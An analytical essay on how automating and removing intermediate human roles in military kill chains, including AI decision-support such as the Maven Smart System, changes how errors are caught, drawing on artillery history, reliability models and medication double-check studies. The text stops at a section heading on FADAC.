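# What removing intermediate human roles from kill chains does to error catching

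## The people between sensor and weapon

A kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The US Air Force counts six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Armed forces have usually placed people in intermediate roles between whoever finds the target and whoever fires. These people plot positions, work out settings, pass on messages or give approval. Some are relays, whose official job is only to pass information on.

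Automation has been reducing the number of these roles since at least the 1980s, and software that uses AI has taken over more of the work since about 2020. This saves time and requires fewer people. But someone who passes on a target location can also notice that it is wrong, and any step at which a person or a program can detect an error and stop it is a check, whatever its official purpose. Whether removing a job that looked like mere relaying also removes a check depends on the job and on what the person doing it knew that the others in the chain did not.

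### An artillery mission by voice

Before digital links, an American artillery mission ran on radio, maps and paper. It started with the forward observer, a soldier close enough to the front to see the target. Using only binoculars, a map and a compass, the observer sent a "call for fire" that said where the target was, what it was and how to engage it. The observer was the only person in the chain who could notice that a supposed enemy column was a line of refugees, but was badly placed to notice a misread map.

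The fire support officer sat with the infantry or tank unit that the guns supported. The officer heard each call for fire, checked the target's position against the unit's map of patrols and boundaries, and either allowed the mission or stopped it. The officer had not seen the target but might know that a friendly platoon had moved to that position an hour earlier.

The call then went to the fire direction centre, the team that turned a target location into settings for the guns. A radio operator wrote it down, and chart operators plotted the target and measured its range and direction. Another soldier worked out the barrel's elevation, the propellant charge and the fuze setting, and an officer decided how many rounds to fire. These people could notice that two charts disagreed, or that the plotted point lay behind their own infantry. The gun crew received only a few numbers. Most crews had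 no picture of the target, but they could see when their barrel pointed in a different direction from those beside it.

### An air-defence engagement

A surface-to-air missile battery has minutes at best, and sometimes seconds, to decide whether to fire. Its radar operator receives a track, which is a moving symbol with a height, speed and course. The operator also receives the result of an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The operator passes on a classification and can notice when the track's behaviour does not fit it. For example, an attacker would be unlikely to fly steadily down a published return route.

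The officer who controls the battery's fire receives that classification, compares it with the rules of engagement, and either fires or asks the battalion. This officer may also know that the radar has been producing false tracks all evening. Battalion staff receive tracks from several batteries and send orders to engage or hold, so they can notice when two radars identify the same aircraft differently. Higher command has the flight schedules and reports from other radars, so it can notice that one of its own aircraft is due at that spot. Against a ballistic missile, the upper levels may not have time to contribute.

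The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). In that mode, no one passes the track to another person.

### A planned air strike

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a US cycle for planned air strikes that takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the day's flying. Developing and nominating targets takes 24 of those hours, and matching targets to weapons and aircraft takes 30, with some overlap between the two stages.

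An intelligence analyst uses imagery, intercepted signals and reports to judge what military use a building has, and can notice when that use has changed. The analyst's judgement goes into a database, which Smith (2025), in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting*, identifies as the Modernized Integrated Database. A target developer takes the record, adds aim points and the expected effect, checks the location against the no-strike list (a register of protected sites such as hospitals and schools) and nominates the building as a target. A developer with a recent photograph can notice that it does not match the old record.

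Specialists then estimate the harm to civilians. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to the Air Force press account *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), they modelled blast, fragmentation and the direction of attack, and their report went up the chain of command if the estimate was high, as far as the secretary of defense if necessary. A military lawyer receives the folder with that estimate and advises on whether the strike is lawful. The lawyer can notice that the evidence of military use is weak or five years old. The approving commander usually sees a summary, and can notice that the strike no longer serves the plan. The aircrew comes last and has coordinates, a weapon and a strike time. If they can see the target through the aircraft's sensors, they may notice people who should not be there. This check is lost if they release the weapon from far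 away or through cloud, or if the strike uses a cruise missile, which has no crew.

### Designed and incidental checks

The second chart in the fire direction centre is a designed check, included in the procedure because one person's plotting will sometimes be wrong. The civilian-harm estimate and the lawyer's review are also designed checks. An incidental check is one that nobody planned. For example, a radio operator whose job is to write down coordinates might recognise them as the position of a patrol the operator spoke to ten minutes earlier.

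The difference between designed and incidental checks matters most when an army automates. Designed checks are in the manual, so an engineer can copy them into software and a tester can measure their catch rate, the share of errors reaching them that they stop. Incidental checks appear in no specification, and they depend on what a particular person happens to know, whether that person is paying attention, and whether anyone listens when they speak up. An army that removes a relay therefore does not know which incidental checks it has lost.

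The value of these people as checks is easy to overstate. The radio operator usually knows nothing useful about the target, and a tired operator can write a 3 for an 8. A check also needs some independence to be useful. If the analyst, developer, lawyer and commander all read the same outdated record, they will miss the same error, and a fifth reader of that record adds very little. The gun crew has almost no information, but it is of a different kind.

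The division between the two sorts of check can vary between headquarters. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* describes the American cell that handled urgent air targets in the 2003 war. Its officers sat together, shared all their information and kept watch on friendly aircraft and ground forces while they arranged strikes. Watching for friendly fire was part of that cell's work, but in another headquarters someone with the same knowledge might not have had that duty.

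### What Maven takes over

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented American case of AI in these chains. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or describes targets for a person who formally decides. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017, and its main software contractor is the data company Palantir.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the software is used to get from sensor data to a strike. Maven gathers feeds from drones, satellites, radar and other sources; US Central Command's version drew on 179 of them in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around possible targets, which a human analyst is supposed to validate. The user picks a target, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons and ranks them by measures such as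 time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that for artillery, once a human has approved the target data and fire orders, the system automatically sends them to the guns' own command software.

A human still approves strikes, and most of the work being removed is in the steps between the sensor and the weapon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a March 2026 presentation quoted by CSIS that the job used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". Each of those people briefly had the detection on a screen, but nobody has published a count of how often one of them saw something wrong with it.

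The time savings are large, though the most quoted one has a weak baseline. In Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, a general of the XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed Maven for targeting, recalls an exercise in late 2020. An algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite imagery, and it took 743 minutes to pass the target digitally to a Marine missile unit. By 2024 this took less than one minute. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, so the 743 minutes probably reflects early problems with the system more than the normal speed of the older method. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a smaller saving from the same exercise series, in which a decision that might have taken as long as five hours took one, reportedly with better accuracy.

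Users can still act as a check on the software. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that soldiers noticed the algorithms getting worse as the weather changed, and that operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped.

### Where "2,000 to 20" and "1,000 an hour" come from

Nearly every account of Maven includes two figures. One is that 20 soldiers now do targeting work that took 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the other is a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Both come from Probasco's study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which drew on interviews and a visit to one exercise.

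Probasco's claim is narrower than the later versions. It says the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, had shown "an ability to match the performance" of the 2003 cell for time-critical targets, which "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. The passage cites no document for either headcount and does not define performance. Two years later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people had accomplished work that "had required" 2,000, citing only the 2024 study. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, went further and wrote that 2,000 people had worked the targeting process for the entire war and that 20 soldiers handled the same volume. The sources also disagree on the date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give 2022, while CSIS cites exercises in 2023 and 2024.

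Records from 2003 make the contrast look quite different. Orban, writing for Air Force public affairs during the war, says the time-sensitive targeting cell had 25 people. The U.S. Air Force, in *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), says the whole air operations centre, which included that cell, had 1,966 staff on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. The "more than two thousand" probably comes from that total, though no source confirms this. If so, that figure covers the headquarters staff of an air campaign that flew 41,404 sorties in 30 days, including the people who planned refuelling and managed airspace. Only about 43 percent of the centre's staff had formal training for such a centre.

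The cells themselves compare at about 25 people to 20. Counting everyone who supported the 2003 cell would be fair only if the count for the other side also included the satellite operators, the engineers whom contractors placed alongside the soldiers, and the staff of at least 21 software and AI companies. The output is uncertain too. Over 720 hours in 2003, the coalition flew 156 missions against time-sensitive targets (leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction) and 686 against other mobile or important ones, a little more than one mission an hour in total. If this was the performance that the corps matched, it did so in exercises, against practice targets. Maven may well save a lot of labour, but these figures can't show a hundredfold saving. They don't measure errors either, and nobody reports how many false targets (people, objects or places wrongly treated as lawful military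 targets) either cell let through.

According to Probasco, Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. Baker calculates that this allows 3.6 seconds per decision, or 72 seconds of one person's time in a team of 20. This combines two figures that Probasco kept separate, since the goal was for firing units and not the 20-person cell. The calculation is still useful because those 72 seconds are all the human time available for each decision. If three people each look at every target, they get 24 seconds apiece.

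Real operations have run slower than that. According to CSIS, more than 1,000 targets were struck with Maven's help on the first day of the 2026 US war with Iran, or about 42 an hour. *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026) reports a sworn statement by Stanley that gives 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about 21 an hour. Neither rate shows how long anyone looked at a given target, because strikes are not the same as decisions and planners can settle many targets before a war begins.

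### Why shorten the chain at all

Many targets are visible only briefly. *Compressing the Kill Chain*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the examples of Serb tanks under trees in 1999 and Taliban fighters in caves. It describes an Air Force effort to cut time from each stage of the chain and from the "seams" between stages, where people relay information. Delay also causes errors. Once a missile launcher has driven off, a strike on its old coordinates could hit whoever is there now, and a careful check of the original photograph will not reveal that the launcher has left.

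In 2003, planning air attacks 24 to 96 hours ahead did not suit the fast-moving 3rd Infantry Division, according to a division report carried by StrategyPage (2024). Speed matters even more to troops under fire. Orban quotes an officer of the 2003 cell who said it had provided support to special operations teams within two to three minutes. Orban also describes a bomber on its way home that turned back to help soldiers under attack by the Republican Guard. An extra reader in that chain might prevent a wrong strike, but the delay would leave soldiers under fire for longer.

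People also make mistakes when they copy data between systems. In a six-figure map reference, an error of one in the first digit moves the target ten kilometres. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call manual re-entry of data slow and error-prone. They describe planners keeping target lists in spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters could hardly keep consistent, which created a risk of hitting civilians or friendly troops. A direct link between systems removes these copying errors. Joseph Votel, a former head of US Central Command, told Schogol that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Some of what software finds in that information could be a reason not to strike.

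Linking the systems may remove human checks along with the typing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favour these systems, but they expect people to cross-check less once they believe that the software "already cross-checks everything", and leaders to underestimate how many people and how much time judgement still needs. Baker argues that people caught mistakes during the delay, and cites the American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which followed from an outdated target record. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that AI could eliminate the errors people introduce when vetting targets, but that Army doctrine must specify the points at which a person has to intervene.

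Software could make cross-checking easier than it was with eight or nine separate systems, provided it compares independent sources. If it only shows everyone the same record, a wrong coordinate passes unchanged to the analyst, the commander and the guns, and nobody has another version to check it against.

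## When an extra person removes more errors than they add

A relay can correct a wrong message and can also spoil a right one. Whether the chain is better off with that person depends on three shares. Let e be the share of messages that arrive wrong, d the share of those that the relay catches and puts right, and r the share of correct messages that the relay corrupts. Some messages arrive wrong and get past the relay, and these make up e(1−d) of the total. Others arrive right and leave wrong, and these make up (1−e)r. The error rate after the relay is the sum:

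e(1−d) + (1−e)r

Without the relay, the error rate would be e, so the relay helps only if ed > (1−e)r, meaning that they catch more errors than they introduce.

Suppose a person relaying messages catches 40 percent of wrong messages and corrupts 1 percent of correct ones. If 50 messages in 1,000 arrive wrong, the relay catches 20, misses 30 and corrupts 9.5 of the 950 correct ones, so the error rate falls from 5 percent to 3.95 percent. If only 10 in 1,000 arrive wrong, the relay catches 4, misses 6 and corrupts 9.9, so the error rate rises from 1 percent to 1.59 percent. The break-even incoming error rate is r/(d+r), where d is the share of wrong messages the relay catches and r is the share of correct messages they corrupt. Here it is about 2.4 percent. Better equipment upstream can push the incoming error rate below that point, and the relay then adds more errors than they remove, even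 though they do the job as well as before.

An army has to do this calculation separately for each type of error, because the same person can have a different d and r for each. Imagine a clerk who retypes target reports from one system into another (these inputs are also invented). Suppose 0.2 percent of the reports arrive with wrong coordinates. The clerk catches 40 percent of those but mistypes 1 percent of the correct ones, so the share with wrong coordinates rises to about 1.1 percent. Another 5 percent of reports misidentify the target, for example by calling a farm lorry a missile launcher. The clerk, who knows the area a little, catches 10 percent of these and adds none, so their share falls to 4.5 percent.

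The clerk raises the total error rate from 5.2 percent to about 5.6 percent. An army that counted only the total would replace the clerk with a direct link and record an improvement, even though five more false targets per 1,000 reports would go forward. Because the clerk adds errors when typing coordinates but catches false targets when reading the reports, the army could instead send the coordinates over the link and have the clerk keep reading. It would still have to pay the clerk, and the reading would take some time.

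Armies have studied artillery errors since at least 1944, so inputs like these can be known, but they are rarely available for a whole chain.

### Approvals in series

Many people in intermediate roles, such as lawyers and approving commanders, mostly let a target through or stop it rather than rewriting anything. The danger is that they stop valid targets along with false ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models this trade-off for firms and bureaucracies that choose projects. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough, because a project that one firm rejects can still go to another. If each level or firm approves a given project with probability p, a two-level hierarchy approves it with probability p², and a two-firm polyarchy with probability p(2−p). The hierarchy therefore lets through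 fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones.

Reviewers are in series when any one of them can stop a strike. Two missile batteries that can each fire at the same track on their own authority are in parallel, so a friendly aircraft is in danger if either makes a mistake.

Suppose 1,000 candidate targets include 100 false ones, and each reviewer passes 95 percent of valid targets and 50 percent of false ones. These numbers are illustrative, and the results are averages.

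| Reviewers in series | Valid targets passed (of 900) | False targets passed (of 100) | Valid targets the last reviewer rejects for each false one they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 50 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 812 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 772 | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 733 | 6.25 | 6.2 |

Four reviewers stop about 94 of the 100 false targets, but they also reject 167 valid ones. Each new reviewer has fewer false targets left to find and still rejects 5 percent of the valid ones, so the number of valid targets lost for each additional false target stopped nearly doubles with every reviewer. A commander planning strikes on buildings in a city might accept losing six valid targets to avoid hitting one school. But when a battery under missile attack rejects a valid target, that missile lands.

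The number of valid targets rejected for each false one stopped also depends on the share of false targets among the candidates. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were false, the first reviewer would reject about 50 valid targets and stop 5 false ones, a ratio of ten to one. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derive the general result that a hierarchy should have fewer levels when the incoming projects are better or when each evaluation costs more. So the case for many reviewers in sequence gets weaker if targeting software produces lists with a smaller share of false targets than the analysts did, and stronger if the share is larger. An army that has not measured that share can't tell which of these applies.

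Reviewing also takes work. In the example, four reviewers in series do about 3,500 reviews, because the later ones see only what the earlier ones passed. A committee of four that looked at everything would do 4,000, but its members could work at the same time. According to the 1988 paper, decisions made in sequence can take longer, and a project may lose value in the meantime, for example when a competitor wins a patent race. Similarly, a mobile missile launcher loses value as a target while reviewers decide.

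Each level in the model passes on only a yes or a no. An analyst on a good staff would pass on more, such as "probably a barracks, but the photograph is five years old", which gives the next reader something to check. A form with a single approval box has no room for that information, whether a person or a program fills it in.

### Errors that several checkers miss together

The table also assumes that the reviewers err independently. If the same half of the false targets look convincing to every reviewer, four reviewers stop no more false targets than one does.

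Safety analysts ran into this problem when they estimated how often a nuclear plant's staff would fail to correct one another. The standard method comes from Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which had its final edition in 1983. The method goes by the acronym THERP, for Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It distinguishes five levels of dependence between one action and the next, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five follow one formula. If a person working independently fails with probability k, then after the previous person has failed the probability becomes

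w + (1−w)k

where the weight w is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete dependence. Under high dependence this comes to (1+k)/2.

For three checkers who would each miss 10 percent of errors on their own, the formula gives these results:

| Dependence | Chance that a checker misses what the previous one missed | Share of errors that all three miss |
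|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 0.1% |
| Low | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 0.5% |
| High | 55% | 3.0% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

Checkers are thirty times as likely to all miss the same error when they are highly dependent as when they are independent. Two independent checkers would together miss 1 percent of errors, and it would take five highly dependent checkers to match that rate.

The same people can be more dependent for some types of error than for others. Readers who share one outdated record are almost completely dependent for that error, but they may be nearly independent in noticing that the coordinates are in the sea. Replacing some of them with software does not guarantee independence, since different AI models can also make the same mistakes.

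The precision of the table is misleading, though. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended revising them once data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. The estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20 percent to 100 percent. Each rests on only 12 to 16 trials, with one or two joint failures. The eight include no pair without a joint failure, which probably pushes the estimates up. The data also concern successive actions by the same operator, and two separate checkers might be less alike.

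In the same experiment, dependence was lower when the two actions took place in different windows of the control display, though the analysis is preliminary and the authors are still adding data. Someone who reviews a target on a different screen, from different data, may likewise be less likely to repeat a colleague's mistake. In 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a newer model that describes how the first failure changes the situation in which the next person acts. For a targeting staff, asking how that situation changes seems more useful than rating dependence as "moderate" or "high".

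The handbook also includes estimates of how often a checker fails to detect someone else's error. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, explain that most of the handbook's error probabilities are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that the uncertainty ranges around them are subjective judgements. Unless the handbook states otherwise, the figures apply to experienced staff in normal conditions, without the stress of an emergency. Most concern actions that follow a rule, and Bell and Swain found relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision. The estimates are therefore a better guide to the performance of someone comparing two grid references in a quiet headquarters than to that of someone judging, during an attack, whether a building still has a military use.

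### Checking less because others check too

Adding a checker can also change how the existing ones behave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), by the design writer Don Norman, summarises the reasons. One is that a shared failure can disable every backup at once. Sagan also expected people to shirk when they know others are on watch, and to take bigger risks because they trust the backup.

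Norman's example of shirking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people reviewed before it crashed in 2004, apparently because its switches were upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason. That may be true, but shared error fits the case equally well, since 100 people who study the same drawing can all miss the same mistake.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) changes the assumptions in Sagan's model and shows that the effect of adding guards depends on how much each addition makes the others shirk. Sagan's illustrative guard is 75 percent effective alone and loses 15 percentage points for every colleague added. If one successful guard is enough, two guards are 84 percent effective, four are 76 percent effective, and six are useless. Bunn instead multiplies each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every addition.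 The group's effectiveness then reaches about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100 percent. No public data showed which curve was right. Bunn adds that a larger force could also make each guard more effective. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and having more colleagues might make them stand and fight.

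There is experimental evidence that people shirk when they share the job of monitoring a machine. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants who shared the task and expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even with their results combined, teams did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as those who worked alone, and adding a second person became worthwhile. This suggests that an army that adds a reviewer to a screen should record what each reviewer catches and share the results with them.

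Reviewers who become less strict because others also check are not necessarily lazy. In Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 model, reviewers choose how strict to be. Under the model's assumptions, it makes sense for each level of a hierarchy to set a lower bar than a firm that decides alone, because reviewers know that someone else will check after them or has already checked. Suppose an army shortens a chain in which three reviewers have each become used to passing 60 percent of false targets, so that together they pass about 22 percent. If it removes one reviewer and the other two keep their habits, the share rises to 36 percent. The remaining two would have to become stricter to prevent this, and they may not do so if nobody tells them what their former colleague used to stop.

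Hospitals have the most data on double-checking, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. A classic study cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two checkers and 2.98 with one. That 29 percent reduction is far less than two independent and attentive people should achieve, and lack of independence is a likely reason. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required double-checks, but only about 1 percent were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse had already heard or seen the first nurse's answer, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

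In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse explains why repeating the whole procedure seems pointless: "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right today". This is usually true, which makes the habit of skipping the repeat hard to break. The same assumption can lead people to keep approving a target record after the building has changed use. Watson and Sides, in *Check Mate*, find that high-hazard industries also trust two-person checks, despite a lack of evidence for them.

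Medicine is only a partial guide to targeting, because two nurses at a bedside have much the same information, while a fire support officer and a gun crew don't. The hospital results are strong evidence against having a second person check the same information, but weaker evidence against adding someone who has different information.

### Why incident reports cannot give catch rates

Incident reports are a poor source for real values of d, because a catch rate depends on how many errors reached the check, and the reports mostly cover the errors that got through. Suppose two headquarters each carry out three wrongful strikes in a year. Reviewers at the first stopped 97 of the 100 false targets that reached them, and reviewers at the second stopped 3 of 6. The catch rates are 97 percent and 50 percent, but the incident reports look the same.

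Errors that someone catches tend to go unrecorded. A radio operator who hears an odd grid reference asks for it again and writes down the right one. Few people would report this, especially if the mistake was their own. A chapter in *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), from the US National Academies, describes a reanalysis of 50 voluntary incident reports from a Dutch chemical plant. The researchers were surprised that very few of the reports concerned errors the reporters had made themselves.

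Investigations are biased because they begin after every check has failed. They always find checks that did not work, and often a place where there was no check. This makes existing checks look useless and adding the missing ones look like the solution. The strike on the school in Minab shows that an outdated record can get all the way through an American targeting process, but not how many such records people stopped in earlier wars or would have stopped in this one.

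Reports of near misses only partly fill the gap. A Hudson Institute paper on nuclear alerts uses Sagan's phrase "the catch 22 of close calls" to describe how hard it is to interpret false alarms that did not lead to a launch. Such an event could mean that the checks work, or that the system produces dangerous errors and has been lucky, and we can't tell which without knowing how many errors arose. Incident reports are still good evidence of how an error can get past several people and what those people had in common.

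### Planting errors and counting

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing how many errors there were to catch, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, researchers planted mistakes in a simulated hospital room where staff prepared a painkiller. Only 55 percent noticed that the patient had a documented allergy to the drug, 60 percent that the name on the wristband did not match the record, and 63 percent that a drug had expired. Doctors were better at spotting the allergy, and nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates. A single average would have hidden this difference, and a hospital that used it to decide whose check to drop could easily choose the wrong one.

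A targeting exercise could work the same way. The organisers would plant swapped digits, outdated records, misidentified vehicles and friendly positions, and count how many of these errors each person stopped. They would also have to track how many correct messages the staff corrupted and how many valid targets they rejected. Measuring a catch rate of about 40 percent for one type of error, to within five percentage points either way at 95 percent confidence, would take around 370 planted errors of that type.

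Giving the same planted errors to several people would also measure dependence. Suppose a second reviewer misses 20 percent of the errors when working alone. In the real sequence, the first reviewer misses 20 out of 100 errors, and the second then misses 12 of those 20. If their misses were independent, the second would be expected to miss only 4. The formula that Yang and Park use gives a weight of (12−4)/(20−4), or one half, which is the handbook's value for "high" dependence. An army could then change one thing, such as hiding the first reviewer's verdict or giving the second a different photograph, and see whether the weight falls.

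Bunn made a similar proposal for nuclear guards, who already fight mock attackers in regular tests. Bunn wanted teams independent of the guard forces to design the exercises, but also saw the method's main weakness, which is that people who know they are being tested are unlikely to shirk as they might on an ordinary night. The measured catch rate may therefore be too high.

For incidental checks, the bias could be in the opposite direction. A radio operator who recognises a patrol's position relies on memory of earlier calls, and a short exercise with invented patrols gives them few calls to remember. Records from real operations would help. Before removing a relay, an army could spend some months logging every message the relay received and sent and every question the relay asked, and have someone else establish which version was right. It would also have to check a random sample of the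 messages that nobody questioned, because the missed errors are among them.

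## Recomputing the firing data in artillery

A manual fire direction centre began by finding the target's range and direction from the guns. Suppose a target lies 3,000 metres east and 4,000 metres north of the guns. The range is √(3,000² + 4,000²), or 5,000 metres. The direction is about 37 degrees east of north, the angle whose tangent is 3,000/4,000. Gunners measure angles in mils, with 6,400 to a full circle, so the direction is about 655 mils. At 5,000 metres, an error of one mil moves the shell about five metres sideways.

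A chart operator read the range and direction off a chart, without calculating them, by placing a range-deflection fan on the guns' plotted position. The fan is a ruler that pivots across an angle scale. A soldier with the job title "computer" then used a graphical firing table, a type of slide rule, to find the barrel's elevation for that range and powder charge, along with the setting for a time fuze. If the target was 100 metres higher than the guns, the team added about 20 mils to the elevation, an adjustment called site. The team also corrected for wind, air density, powder temperature and worn barrels. They sent the direction to the guns as a deflection, an angle that the gunner set on a sight lined up with fixed aiming stakes.

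Someone could make a mistake at each step. The War Department's *Field Artillery Gunnery* (1945) lists common mistakes in an appendix, with ways to prevent or detect them. A soldier who measures a 1:20,000 chart with the 1:21,120 scale gets every range wrong by more than 5 percent, and one who swaps two digits can turn 14,275 into 12,475. The manual prescribes an independent check or supervision for plotting mistakes, and comparison or supervision for mistakes with the fan or the slide rule.

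Each battery's guns shot a little differently, so two computers could get different elevations for the same range without either being wrong. In one of the manual's examples, the two batteries need elevations of 316 and 304 mils. The manual therefore suggests that the computers read out their K's, the range corrections in yards per 1,000 yards that each had set on the slide rule. Comparing the K's could expose a wrong correction even when the elevations were supposed to differ.

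The appendix covers measuring, calculating, passing on and setting numbers, but none of its entries concerns whether the observer identified the target correctly. The checks also took time. The War Department's *Field Artillery Field Manual, Firing* (1939) usually limited checks of gun settings during firing to lulls in the action. When the guns were firing close to friendly troops, it called constant checking by the officers at the guns "indispensable", but required that it cause as little delay as possible.

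### What the Army counted in 1944

In April 1944 the US Army ordered a study of where its artillery made mistakes. The Armored Medical Research Laboratory's *Study of Errors in Field Artillery Practice* (1944) combines observations of trainees and a division at Fort Bragg with records from the Field Artillery School at Fort Sill. It is a preliminary survey, and most of its figures come from training rather than combat.

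The largest tally covers 1,765 errors that school troops made at the gun position over two years. About 80 percent happened at the guns, and the other 20 percent were mistakes by the executive, the officer in charge of the gun position. There is no count of missions to go with this tally, so it gives no error rate. A smaller one does, with 56 errors in 95 firing problems:

| Mistake at the gun position | Number | Size |
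|---|---|---|
| Wrong deflection at a gun | 24 | 3 to 405 mils |
| Wrong elevation at a gun | 10 | 10 to 100 mils |
| Wrong site at a gun | 3 | 7 to 30 mils |
| Wrong charge or fuze setting | 11 | 300 to 2,500 yards |
| Executive pointed the battery in the wrong direction | 8 | 37 to 403 mils |

Soldiers made these errors at the guns, so a second computation in the fire direction centre would not have caught them. Better training did not eliminate them. A well-trained battalion at Fort Bragg fired 16 problems and made 15 errors, with at least one error in 10 of the problems.

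A quarter of the 56 errors were exactly 100 mils, which at 5,000 metres puts a shell almost 500 metres to one side. They happened because the sight showed the hundreds on one scale and the tens and units on another. In a test where the testers mostly chose angles close to an even hundred, experienced men made 16 such errors in 340 readings. Inexperienced men made about four times as many errors overall, in much the same pattern. A better scale would prevent many of these errors without anyone having to catch them.

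The study gives something close to a catch rate for message errors. The school's communications department found an average of three communication errors per mission, and soldiers corrected two-thirds of them before firing, leaving about one uncorrected. The laboratory doesn't say how many missions the department observed or who caught the errors, so the corrections can't be credited to any particular job. The corrections took time, and fewer shells from the different batteries then landed together. The same department found about one error per mission in the fire direction centre, but the laboratory doesn't report how many of those were caught.

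Asking for a check could cause an error. In one case, the guns received an order to shift 110 mils left and then another to shift 10 mils right, for a total of 100 left. A gunner asked for confirmation and heard "Command was L 100". This was the correct total, but the gunner took it as a replacement for the second shift and added it to the first, ending up 210 mils left, an error of 110.

A gunner who receives a complete value has nothing to remember or add up, so a missed or repeated message does less damage. This may help explain why elevation errors were rarer than deflection errors. The Armored Medical Research Laboratory's *Analysis of Requirements for Eliminating Errors in Laying Guns in Elevation* (1945) gives as the most important reason that crews received elevation as a complete value each time, rather than as a change to the previous one. Elevation changes were also smaller.

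An observer adjusting fire with a few ranging shots would usually notice an error that put a shell 500 metres off, and could correct it. A small error could go unnoticed for longer and waste more ammunition. But when a battalion fired without ranging shots to surprise the enemy, nobody saw any error until the full volley had landed.

British gun crews in the Second World War could lose a check on the charge even when every task at the gun still had someone to do it. According to *Errors and Mistakes*, a page on the history site British Artillery in World War 2, the loader prepared the charge, the layer set the sights and the detachment commander checked both. The smallest official crew for a 25-pounder was four, but crews of six often worked in two shifts of three so that half of them could rest. The commander then had to act as loader, and no one was assigned to check the commander's charge.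 The soldier who rammed the shell might notice a wrong charge, but was not officially responsible for checking it.

### Reports from Vietnam

American artillery units in the Vietnam era received incident reports that described other units' mistakes without naming the units. The headings in The Mighty Ninth's *Artillery Incident Reports* include a wrong charge, "serious miscommunication", mixed data sent to the guns and mixed-up target numbers. The War Department and the Fort Knox laboratory had described much the same kinds of mistake in the 1940s. Because the reports were warnings about things that had gone wrong, they can't show how often the procedures worked.

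Two of the headings concern harassment and interdiction fire, which gunners aimed at places the enemy might use. Mixed-up target numbers are especially dangerous in these missions. If the fire direction centre looks up the wrong number in its list, two people can correctly compute the data for the wrong place, and there is often no observer to see where the shells land.

In the same collection, Doug Johnson, then a brigade liaison officer, describes giving permission to fire "over some objections" during an attack on American positions. Battery A fired two volleys, and some of the shells landed in a refugee camp and caused civilian casualties. Johnson says a radar fix on the enemy mortars was a major factor in the decision, and that the mortar fire stopped immediately afterwards.

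Johnson does not say who objected or why. They may have known that the camp was there or had a more general worry about firing. Johnson doesn't suggest that anyone had miscalculated, and recomputing the data would only have confirmed where the guns were pointing. An officer with the authority to overrule the objection did so while the unit was under attack.

### FADAC and the second team

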